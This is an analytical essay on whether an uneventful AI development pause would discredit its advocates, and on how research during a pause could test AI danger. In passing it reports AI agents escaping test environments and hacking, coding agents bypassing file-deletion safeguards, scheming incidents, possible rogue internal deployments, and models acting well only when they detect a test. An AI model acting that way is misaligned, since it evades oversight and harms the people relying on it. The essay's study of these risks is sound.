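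In 2023, the columnist Peggy Noonan used the Y2K comparison to argue for taking AI seriously, urging people to focus "as if this is Y2K, only real." The words "only real" imply that Y2K was a false alarm.

Pointing to the Y2K repairs doesn't fully answer the comparison, though. Part of the Y2K alarm was false, including the fears about embedded chips, and some of today's fears about AI may prove false too. The people who signed the 2023 letter also can't say that a pause prevented the harms they warned about, since there was no pause.

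Much of the hostility towards people who warn about AI concerns their motives and credibility, not whether the harm they predicted has failed to occur. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, suspects the industry of spreading scare stories to attract investment. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. The Daily Wire mocked Coxon for turning whistleblower after a few months at Anthropic. Critics could have made all these objections on the day of the first warning, and they might make them even if a warning were correct.

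### Whether the warners lost credibility

Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's resignation attracted more attention than Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 or Ilya Sutskever's from OpenAI in 2024, although Hinton is a Nobel laureate and Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. Attention should have fallen with each new warning if people who warn about AI lost credibility with every quiet year.

Polls also show widespread concern about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% think development is too slow. According to the Center for AI Safety, 63% told Pew in 2026 that AI is "advancing too quickly." In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask,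 more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) found more negative than positive views in all five surveys it compared.

Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2021, 37% said it did, compared with 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. The share barely changed between 2023 and 2025, even though companies ignored the letter and no catastrophe happened in that time.

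Some people who build AI have moved towards the letter's position. In early 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted to proceed cautiously but not to stop. By September 2026 he was saying that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a plan for companies, and then governments, to coordinate a slowdown, with outside evaluators working inside the laboratories. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him.

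Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, arguing that each company could set its own pace. Altman also said that "pacing" did not mean stopping. These executives have commercial interests both for and against a slowdown, so their views are weak evidence about the danger. But they do show that some executives were not too embarrassed to propose a slowdown after more than three years without a catastrophe.

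All this counts against a simple rule that quiet years discredit people who give warnings. It doesn't show that quiet years have no effect, because these years were not entirely quiet. The September alarm came soon after OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and carried out a hack. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) discusses the episode and calls the debate that followed "absurd and irresponsible." Employers were also attributing layoffs to AI. A person who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may be thinking of the hack, the layoffs, or their electricity bill.

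People can truthfully tell a pollster that they are concerned about AI without trusting those who want to pause it. For example, Jones writes for a British campaign against the harms of AI, but in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) he dismisses the industry's predictions of extinction as self-promotion and says of its past alarms, "None of that has come to pass." In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus defends Coxon against false stories about his career and agrees that AI is already doing harm, but rejects the idea that it will kill everyone by 2030.

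## Whether a pause without a catastrophe would discredit its advocates

Warnings about AI have so far cost the public little. Developers ignored the 2023 letter, and the restrictions of 2026 lasted a few months at most. A general pause would cost much more, and if no catastrophe followed, people might turn on those who had called for it. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. No catastrophe occurs during the pause.
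2. People put this down to the absence of danger and not to the pause.
3. They hold that judgement against the people who called for the pause.
4. The advocates' loss of standing weakens support for continuing the pause, or for pausing again later.

Moderate doubts about each premise compound. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be 24%. But support could fade without anyone blaming the advocates, if voters decided that the pause had been reasonable but turned out to be unnecessary.

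The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In one, the pause comes too early, people conclude it was pointless, and they become less willing to pause later, when it would have been useful. In another, nobody heeds the calls for a pause, no catastrophe occurs, and those who gave the warning are discredited. The four-premise argument combines the two, although Bostrom describes advocates being discredited only when no pause takes place. He gives no evidence or probabilities for either outcome, and calls the ways a pause could backfire "many and quite plausible."

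### How quiet a pause would be

A pause would probably end without a catastrophe whether or not AI is dangerous. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. A two-year pause would then have about a 98% chance of ending without extinction even if it did not reduce the risk.

A pause without a catastrophe might still bring lesser harms. It would stop developers from building more capable systems, but people would keep using the existing ones. Criminals would get better at using them, agents would sometimes break out of their test environments, and employers would keep replacing staff. Incidents of this kind have occurred since 2023 without a catastrophe, and public concern about AI has persisted.

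An incident during a pause, such as a hack by an AI agent, could help the pause's advocates by reminding people that AI systems can misbehave, or hurt them because the pause failed to prevent it. Bostrom adds that a pause would leave the world exposed for longer to dangers from existing AI that more advanced AI might have helped to control.

### What people could learn from it

If the feared disaster can come only from systems that the pause stops anyone from building, the pause removes all of the risk while it lasts. In the earlier formula, *e* is 1 and the answer is *a*, the probability people started with. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the threat was real should still think so after two or even twenty years without a disaster. In practice, a few developers might cheat. If the pause removed 95% of the risk, and a real threat had a 60% chance of causing disaster without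 the pause, the estimate should fall from 50% to 49%.

Someone who forgot about the pause would treat that period like the unpaused years after 2023, which are strong evidence only against people who expected disaster soon. This is awkward for the advocates. The nearer they say the danger is, the stronger their case for pausing now, but the stranger the lack of a catastrophe will seem to anyone who forgets why none occurred.

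A pause without a catastrophe is some evidence that the AI systems already in use cannot cause one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that existing AI is capable of causing a catastrophe, and that if it is capable, there is a 50% chance it would cause one during the pause. After a quiet pause, they should lower the 20% to about 11%. They would then have a fair reason to say that developers could have gone somewhat further before stopping.

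People might correctly conclude that a pause came too early, but the absence of a catastrophe during it can't support the claim that more advanced AI was never dangerous. Critics would be tempted to go from the first claim to the second. The first is still uncomfortable for the pause's advocates, but it is about timing and leaves the case for a later pause intact.

A six-month pause in 2023 probably would have been too early in this sense, since developers went far beyond GPT-4 without a catastrophe. One reader who attacked Bostrom's list conceded this, but thought the worry unlikely to apply to a pause in 2026. He didn't say why, but the obvious reason is that AI has become much more capable since 2023.

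The economics writer Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to wipe out humanity within three years. If he is right, a pause that began in late 2026 and ended before late 2029 would not prevent an extinction during that time, though researchers could still use it to prepare. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, and he says his views are independent of the sponsorship. Plenty of people without a sponsor hold similar views, so if a pause began tomorrow, many people would already be convinced it was premature.

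All this assumes that everybody pauses. If American developers stopped and Chinese ones went on to build far more capable systems, the Chinese experience would be the sort of evidence Italy seemed to offer about Y2K. With the figures used earlier, an estimate of 50% should fall to 29% if one unprotected place escapes disaster. Advocates of a pause by one country or company therefore risk their reputations more, and would deserve some of the embarrassment if rivals' systems proved safe.

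### Whether people would forget the pause

Many people expect the public to draw the wrong conclusion if a pause passes without a catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, records six speakers who said that complacency delays AI safety, partly because no catastrophe has happened yet. This is evidence of what those six speakers believe about other people, not of how the public would react.

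The experiments by Kominsky and colleagues are weak evidence that a pause without a catastrophe would not discredit its advocates, since success made people slightly less critical of a costly measure. Most Americans also credited the Y2K repairs with preventing problems just after the date changed.

An AI pause is also easier to understand than a software repair. To see why Y2K passed quietly, people had to know that programmers had spent years fixing obscure code. During a pause, anyone could see that an AI that hasn't been built can't hurt them, and the news would presumably be full of arguments about when to build it.

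Two findings should still worry the advocates. In the experiments, people moved towards "overreaction" when they read that no disaster would have occurred anyway, and by 2024 most Americans YouGov polled called Y2K exaggerated. It seems that people rarely decide on their own in the first weeks that a threat was a false alarm, but they may accept this later, or when somebody tells them there was never any danger. A pause lasting years would give critics plenty of time to make that argument.

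### Whether they would blame the advocates

The scientists behind the recombinant DNA moratorium kept their standing even though most of their fears proved unfounded. They had admitted they didn't know how dangerous the experiments were, and the experiments they stopped were their own. Most campaigners for an AI pause, by contrast, want other people to stop working, and some sound very sure of what will happen otherwise, as in the title of the best-known recent book on their side, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

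That title is safer than it sounds because it only predicts what will happen if somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If a pause works, nobody builds it, and the claim goes untested. An advocate who instead says AI will kill everyone by 2030 gives critics a date after which they can call the forecast wrong, and many listeners won't remember that it assumed no pause.

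Advocates also risk their reputations if nobody listens to them. Bostrom's list includes the case where they are discredited after their warning goes unheeded. In that case the absence of a catastrophe does count against them, because there was no pause to explain it. A public that reasoned well would think less of advocates who had been ignored for ten uneventful years than of advocates who had got their pause. On this reasoning, advocates who cared only about their credibility should want the pause to happen.

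Nobody lost anything when the 2023 open letter calling for an AI pause was ignored, but an actual pause could lose some people their savings or jobs, and they would resent it. There is little evidence on whether they would blame the pause's advocates. Y2K's reputation for waste seems to have done little harm to the institutions that handled it, but nobody had investments that depended on the bug being harmless.

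Campaigners might also share the blame for a pause that people came to regret. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September 2026 that several chief executives of AI companies had begun asking for a slowdown. If they joined in the pause, the public could blame them, the politicians who passed the law or the campaigners. The executives have the most money to defend themselves, so the campaigners may not be the group blamed least.

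### Comparing a pause with the earlier cases

If people see an AI pause as a false alarm, support for it could fall. How much depends on the circumstances, five of which differ from those in the historical cases.

| | Y2K | Ozone layer | Recombinant DNA | AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can people measure the danger?** | Partly, by testing systems with later dates | Yes, every year | Largely, in contained experiments | In existing systems, but not in unbuilt ones |
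| **Is there an end date?** | Yes, fixed by the calendar | No, the restrictions last for decades | No fixed date, but a conference after seven months decided what came next | It depends on the design |
| **Do the costs continue?** | Hardly, once the repairs are done | They are small once factories have converted | They shrank as the rules were loosened | Yes, and they may grow |
| **Who bears them?** | Governments and companies | Manufacturers and some users | The biologists themselves | Developers and investors, and anyone who would have benefited from better AI |
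| **Does an organized opponent gain from the false-alarm reading?** | Hardly anyone | CFC makers at first, later some farmers | Researchers who wanted to resume | Companies and investors that want to resume |

On most of these points, an AI pause is in the weakest position of the four. The ozone hole reappeared every spring, which reminded people why the treaty existed, and a pause would have no equivalent reminder. The closest match to a pause may be the phase-out of methyl bromide, which high costs and organized growers delayed for years but did not stop.

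How much ordinary people would feel the effects of a pause is disputed. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, predicts that the most visible losses from restraint will grow as businesses, armies and households come to depend on AI. It recommends letting people keep using the systems they already have, which would limit those losses because most users would miss out only on improvements they had never seen.

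A pause also has a downside that is as hard to see as its benefit. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 124 million over two years, and Bostrom thinks that superintelligence could eventually cure most of what kills them. Nobody could say which of these people, if any, would have lived without the pause, just as nobody could point to the people the pause had saved. In a dispute over these two groups, the side with more money for advertising would have an advantage.

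Investors are easier to identify and have an obvious interest in calling the danger exaggerated. Company heads are harder to place, because those who want a slower pace don't necessarily want a pause. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable," though Amodei added that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. An executive who accepted a pause under pressure would have good commercial reasons to question the pause again a year later.

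### Whether support would fade or harden

Governments can keep a pause going for reasons that have little to do with its advocates' reputation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models the choice as one of national self-interest, in which a moratorium serves a state when the expected harm from losing control of AI is high enough relative to other stakes, such as the advantage of developing it first. If an uneventful pause lowered officials' estimate of that harm, it would matter a great deal to their decision to continue if the estimate had been just above the threshold, but hardly at all if it had been well above it.

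Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in June 2026 for pausing AI development as soon as possible. One reason people give for waiting, she wrote, is that the public might turn against AI safety work if a pause happened and AI then did not seem about to destroy the world. She thought it at least as likely that a pause now would make a later one much easier. Many people don't support a pause because they assume it can't be done, she wrote, and doing it once would show that it can. It would also leave mechanisms in place, such as ways of checking that developers had stopped.

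Some who answered her were unconvinced. One cited COVID-19, saying he doubted that the world was as prepared for a pandemic as it had been in 2020, given the politics of the restrictions. Others replied that lockdowns had disrupted everybody's daily life, which an AI pause would not, and that the pandemic had also taught governments how to develop vaccines fast. The doubter then refined his objection, arguing that whether doing something once makes it easier to repeat depends on whether people think, during it and afterwards, that it was fair, effective and worthwhile.

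That seems right, and it makes Grace's general rule less useful than it looks. History partly supports her. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol three years after signing it, and again later, but they were driven by news that the ozone layer was thinning faster. The American pause on gain-of-function research ended quietly in 2017, and a president ordered another in 2025, after years of argument over whether COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory. Precedent may have helped in both cases, but new alarm was clearly much of the reason governments acted.

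Another reader gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely. He was thinking of a pause that came while the immediate risk was low, let China catch up, or let powerful companies say, probably correctly, that it had achieved little. A further objection was that most people who oppose a pause do so because they don't believe AI will be dangerous soon, not because they think a pause is impossible. A successful pause would do nothing to persuade them.

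Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded Mechanize, has the opposite fear, that a pause would never end. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI in a way that delayed it by more than ten years and had no predictable expiry date. He pointed out that some moratoriums had ended quickly, including the scientists' voluntary one on recombinant DNA, while others had become lasting bans. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear programme for three months, and it eventually closed every reactor.

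His main reason is that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe. If the law required proof before developers could resume, they might not be able to supply it for decades. A longer pause would also leave developers with more computing power when it ended and make governments more nervous about letting them use it.

Barnett's examples weaken the claim that a ban is discredited when no disaster happens. Bans on human reproductive cloning have lasted for decades without a cloning disaster, and few politicians are campaigning to lift them. Another of his examples, a moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958, broke down before it became a treaty, but that was because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, not because anyone had decided that fallout was harmless. Noncompliance by rivals looks like a more serious threat to an AI pause than a loss of concern among voters.

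However, hardly any company was losing much money because it couldn't clone people. Bans like that one survive periods without a catastrophe partly because they cost so little, so it again matters who would pay for a pause.

A newer version of Barnett's fear is that a pause would scare off investors for a long time. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues this in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, attributing AI's quick progress to investors' willingness to keep putting in more money. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of never restarting is low. She compares people who worry about it to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. Her point is a good one for a technology that would make its builders rich, but it's weaker if the obstacle is a law that several governments have to agree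 to repeal.

*Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, by the campaign group PauseAI, proposes a pause with no end date. Developers could resume once it becomes possible to build AI that is provably safe. Because the pause would not be a six-month test, six months without a catastrophe would not discredit it. The condition for resuming is meant to reassure Barnett, but he fears it because he expects that nobody will be able to provide the proof.

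Someone who thinks it 60% likely that a quiet pause would collapse early can give at most 40% to its becoming permanent. Which is more likely probably depends on whether the pause lapses or continues if politicians do nothing. If it lapses unless they vote to renew it, it needs new support each time, which is hard to win after a year in which nothing happened. If it continues until they vote to end it, it can remain in force after it has become unpopular. The four-premise argument is therefore strongest against pauses that need renewing, and Barnett's is strongest against those that don't.

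### An illustration with invented figures

The disagreement between Grace and her critics is partly about sizes, which a simple illustration can separate. The figures here are invented. Suppose that a later pause, at a time when it would matter more, has a 50% chance of adoption if there is no early pause. If there is an early one and people judge it pointless, the chance falls to 30%. If they treat it as a precedent, the chance rises to 60%. Let *q* be the probability that they judge it pointless. The chance of a later pause is then

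0.3*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) = 0.6 − 0.3*q*

The chance of a later pause is below 50% only if *q* is more than one third. If *q* is one half, the chance is 45%, so the early pause does some harm. If *q* is a quarter, the chance is 52.5%, so the early pause helps a little.

The threshold is one third because the loss from a bad reputation, 20 points, is twice the gain from a good precedent, 10 points. If both were 10 points, an early pause would lower the odds only if *q* was above one half. Grace's reader called the odds even, but that judgment is of little use without estimates of how large the two effects are.

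Nobody has measured *q*. Just after the date change, 32% of Americans told CBS News that the Y2K problems had not been serious to begin with. That is almost exactly the threshold, and far more took a dismissive view by 2024. The comparison is rough, because the share of the public that holds a view is not the probability that the view prevails. But the figures suggest that an early pause is more likely to help if the next decision comes soon, while people still remember what the pause was for.

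An early pause might also do some good itself, so the odds of a later pause are only part of what matters. If a later pause is worth 1, an early one is worth *v*, and the benefits simply add up, then pausing early would be worth *v* + 0.3 even if people were certain to judge it pointless, against 0.5 for waiting. Pausing early would then be the better choice if an early pause was worth more than a fifth of a later one. If people were as likely as not to judge it pointless, it would need to be worth only more than a twentieth. For somebody who thinks an early pause would do no good, *v* is zero and the effect on later pauses decides the matter. For somebody who thinks it would do harm by letting less careful developers catch up, *v* is negative and the lower chance of a later pause makes a bad idea worse.

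### Delay or better design

Some serious reasons to pause late have nothing to do with reputation. Bostrom expects researchers to make the fastest progress on safety just after they have a system capable of superintelligence and before they release it, because they can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to build such a system quickly and then wait a few months or years before releasing it. He counts only the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die while waiting.

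In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) makes a related argument about companies with a lead of a few months over less careful rivals. They can use that lead only once, and it would help them most at the last moment, when they have the most advanced AI to assist them. But he prefers a worldwide pause lasting decades if possible, so his argument is about what to do if governments fail to agree on one, and isn't a reason for them to delay trying.

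Fear of being discredited is a much weaker reason to delay, partly because waiting doesn't protect anyone's reputation. An advocate who keeps quiet until the danger is obvious may never be wrong in public, but won't have helped anyone prepare. One who keeps warning while nobody pauses is in the position Bostrom describes, where each year without a catastrophe counts as evidence against the warning.

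Waiting also depends on people being able to stop quickly once they are convinced. Several of Grace's readers pointed to June 2026, when the US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 and Anthropic cut off public access. That shows officials can take a finished product away from its users at short notice. Stopping research in several countries, and inspecting to make sure it has stopped, takes much longer. PauseAI thinks getting from protests to a working treaty could take many years. Someone who agrees with Decker that the danger is at least three years away could still want negotiations to start now.

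Support for a pause may not be any easier to find later. *The Closing Window* describes how dependence on AI increases what society would lose by restraining it, while lost jobs and misuse reduce public support for AI. It is hard to say which effect will be stronger.

Several recent proposals would make a pause less vulnerable without postponing it. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop training more capable systems, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume if its example doesn't persuade others to stop. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

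A pause on terms like these can end without anyone having to admit to a false alarm. If Irving's company resumes training because its rivals never stopped, it can point out that their behavior is no evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Critics would still call the episode a waste, and they would have a point if the company had lost customers for nothing.

A pause can be premature even if its terms are good. If the systems in use are far from dangerous, pausing protects people from very little, and they will probably notice. In that case the pause should be delayed, mainly because it would achieve little and only secondarily because it would embarrass its advocates. If dangerous systems might be a year or two away, the same pause could be worth having even if it caused a backlash. The decision depends mostly on how close the danger is, which the two sides already disagreed about before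 anyone brought up reputations.

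## How an AI pause could show whether the danger was real

If nothing terrible happens during a pause, that won't show how close the danger was, but researchers could use the time to look for other evidence. A worldwide pause rules out one of the best kinds, a comparison with a place that faced the same threat and did nothing. Researchers could still study existing models, record incidents, inspect systems that companies have not released, and check predictions that each side made beforehand.

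### Research on existing models

Researchers would look for scheming, among other things. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what its developers or users want. The most useful comparison would be between weaker and stronger models. People should worry more about models that nobody has built yet if the stronger ones scheme more often despite better safety training, and less if they scheme less often. Companies, universities and government institutes could publish results.

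Tests of this kind can mislead in either direction. As Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out, a model may behave well only because something in the test reveals that it is a test. A model may also misbehave because the researchers wrote a scenario that prompted it to play an evil AI.

More tests help less than they seem to if they share a weakness, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses. Suppose each of five tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.03% if the tests fail independently, but still 20% if they all fail for the same reason.

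Even perfect tests would cover only existing models, which are weaker than the ones people fear. The biologists who gave mice bacteria carrying tumour-virus DNA could test the thing they feared directly, but nobody can safely put a very advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this gap is decisive, because engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and those methods must then work the first time on AI that could. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that AI will probably improve gradually, which would leave plenty of intermediate systems to learn from. If they are right, findings on today's models are a decent guide to slightly better ones, though still a poor guide to models many steps away.

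How much researchers could learn also depends on what the pause forbids. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). Researchers could study how existing large models work, but they could not train a new one as large to see whether a different method made it safer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap on computing power under which models would keep improving through better data and algorithms. That would yield more evidence about stronger systems, but it would also allow some of the danger the pause is meant to prevent.

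Under MIRI's draft, a new international body could test new models in secure conditions. It could share summaries, but it would keep the details secret unless its director thought releasing them would reduce the chance of human extinction. The director could easily justify publishing an alarming result on those grounds but could rarely justify publishing a reassuring one, so the public record would tend to be alarming whatever the tests found.

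### Incidents and near misses

Incident records would show how often AI systems already in use do things nobody wanted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and counted 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. In some, coding agents bypassed safeguards against deleting files, and important files were lost.

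The monthly count rose 4.9-fold over that period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But companies were also releasing new models, and people were giving agents more to do. A pause would stop the new releases, but someone would still have to measure how much people use the agents. If agents caused 500 incidents in a million tasks one year and 1,200 in four million tasks the next, the count would more than double, but the rate would fall by 40%.

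Users and journalists would report some incidents, and companies would report others. The EU's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. Near misses need closer investigation. For example, AI agents have broken out of test environments. To judge how close such an escape came to disaster, investigators have to find out what stopped the agent and what it could have done next. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed questions for outside investigators to answer after such events, along with the access they might need.

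A low count would be weak evidence that it was safe to resume because, as Finke points out, the systems in use would be those the pause had allowed. He adds that someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause incidents on purpose. Companies that wanted to resume could also keep quiet about theirs. Many incidents also have little to do with losing control of AI. One database attributed 211 of the 370 incidents it recorded for 2025 to malicious people, and a criminal's use of a chatbot is little evidence of what an AI would do against everyone's wishes.

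### Outsiders with access to unreleased systems

Companies' unreleased models are the closest thing to the systems a pause would prevent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. METR concluded that agents working inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without people's knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR also stated that the companies had not made it leave out anything important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

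That is evidence against calling the alarm false, but it is far from proof of catastrophic danger, because the claim is qualified by "plausibly" and concerns only a small group of agents. During a pause, evaluators could repeat the exercise on the same models for years, with better tools each time.

A clean result would be evidence of safety only if the evaluators could have found a problem. Developers could check this by secretly including models they had trained to misbehave. The polyoma researchers ran a similar check when they confirmed that their cloned DNA could still make mice ill. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular model is dangerous, and the evaluators never raise a false alarm. If they catch nine out of ten planted faults, and real faults are as easy to find, a clean result should lower that estimate to about 9%. If they catch only two out of ten, it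 should fall to about 44%.

Evaluators also have a stake in the results. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, largely to study the risks of AI, and a finding that those risks were small would be awkward for any organisation funded to study them. Sceptics should therefore help design the tests and see the raw results.

### Predictions made before the pause

Advocates and critics of a pause can explain almost any finding afterwards, so they should write down beforehand what they expect. Suppose researchers plan to train models not to deceive people in one kind of task and then check whether the models still deceive people in other kinds. Both sides agree that the deception has an 80% chance of continuing if the danger is real and a 30% chance if it is not. Someone who gave the danger a 50% chance of being real should then raise that to 73% if the deception continues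 and lower it to 22% if it stops.

If both sides had put the chance of this result at 80% whether or not the danger was real, the result should not change anyone's mind, and neither side could fairly cite it. Getting opponents to agree on the two figures is the hard part, but even separate figures would show whether the result could count against each side's view.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find questions that would change people's minds. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters," people with excellent records at predicting events. After eight weeks the median worried participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe threatening humanity's existence by 2100 at 20%, down from 25%. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10%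 to 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030, and one of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

The question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations rather than theory. The worried group said that a "no" would reassure them, because AI would have improved for years without these abilities appearing. During a pause, a "no" would reassure them much less, because AI would not have improved. Predictions for a pause would therefore have to be about research findings rather than what the next models can do.

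A pause might therefore not settle the argument. The questions that mattered most to the worried group tended to be about how to make AI behave as intended, and research on that could continue during a pause. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power, and a pause would prevent many of the demonstrations that might persuade them. If these 22 people are typical, research during a pause would do more to reassure the worried than to alarm the sceptics.

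A good forecasting record on other questions won't settle it either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters, two groups that disagreed about long-term risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

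A better model is METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters made predictions about AI that speeds up AI research. One aim was to make later test results easier to interpret. The group was far too small to show what experts in general believe, but the same method could work for a pause.

### Who has to win the argument

Several years of research could easily leave the question open, and what happened next would then depend on the rules for ending the pause. A fixed-term pause would need new support at each renewal, so if people had stopped thinking about the threat, the pause would end without anyone showing that the danger was gone. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, ran for ten years, got a five-year extension only days before it was due to expire, and has since lapsed, even though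 nuclear missiles are as dangerous as ever.

Finke adds that lobbyists could focus their efforts on a known end date, and that developers who expected the pause to lapse could spend it preparing to race.

The philosopher Toby Ord prefers the word "moratorium" because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, while a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it, he said in a July 2026 interview with Wiblin. He thinks people who want to impose enormous risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence, which puts the burden of proof on the developers. Ord accepts that a moratorium could provoke a backlash or leave many companies just below the limit, ready to race. But he thinks it could also come to seem normal and grow easier to maintain.

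If the alarm was false, that last possibility is a serious drawback. MIRI's summary gives no end date for its halt. The countries would hold a review conference every three years, but fundamental changes would need the consensus of an executive council whose initial members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block the other's attempt to relax the treaty, whatever the research had found. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to cooperate while the others made sure it could not later build superintelligence. *Deconfusing Pauses*, an essay sympathetic to a moratorium lasting decades, warns that such a moratorium would be good only if people eventually lifted it.

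Suppose there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, and a 30% chance that five years of research settles the matter correctly. Otherwise the research settles nothing. A pause that expires after five years would then have a 35% chance of ending despite a real danger, and one that lasts until somebody lifts it would have a 35% chance of continuing despite a false alarm. Someone who thinks the first mistake could kill everyone will prefer the second, but should admit that it is still a mistake and that people would go without medicines and wealth because of it.

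The length of a conditional pause is meant to depend on evidence. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, described the pause he would want if everyone shared his views. It would end once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and start again before developers went beyond that point. He thought this cycle could last for decades. He also worried that if a partial pause ended because people felt its advocates had raised a false alarm, development might go much faster than if there had been no pause.

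A condition can also determine when a pause starts. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model failed certain tests would stop some of its work and notify other developers, who would stop related work too. The developers would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. Supporters argue that people who disagree about how close the danger is can still agree not to build a model that fails such tests, and that a later pause gives researchers stronger models to study. But the tests could miss the danger until it is too late to stop.

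Conditions for ending a pause still place the burden of proof on one side, depending on their wording. "Resume unless researchers find danger" favours the developers when the evidence is unclear, and "resume once researchers show safety" favours the advocates. Whoever writes the test also has a great deal of power over the result. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. The system would have passed a condition based on the first trial.

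Finke's own proposal is a compromise in which governments would limit AI for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This would give advocates time to collect evidence, but also a deadline for saying what evidence would satisfy them. The plan would be better still if both sides registered their predictions in the first year, before they knew which answers would suit them.

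### What should make advocates concede

Barnett and colleagues object that a theory of AI danger is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of citing misbehaviour by current models as support while dismissing friendly behaviour as an act. If advocates treated the findings of a pause the same way, the research would be public relations. They can honestly use incident reports, inspections and forecasts to defend a pause only if that evidence could also have shown that the pause was unnecessary.

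The objection applies to sceptics as well. Barnett and colleagues interpret cheating and blackmail by AI models in tests as human-like behaviour rather than as signs of alien motives, so it is hard to see what misbehaviour by an existing model would count against their view. They should name some. An obvious candidate is a serious attempt by a model to escape, or to sabotage its developers' work, when nobody has prompted or trained it to.

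If evaluators who reliably catch planted faults find no real ones in the strongest existing models, and safety training holds up at least as well in stronger models as in weaker ones, advocates of a pause should concede that existing models show no sign of the danger. Governments should then let developers build a slightly stronger model under supervision. If that model and the next few, each slightly stronger, also behave well, advocates should say publicly that the pause was unnecessary for systems of that strength. They would not have to concede that superintelligence is safe, because nobody would have tested it.

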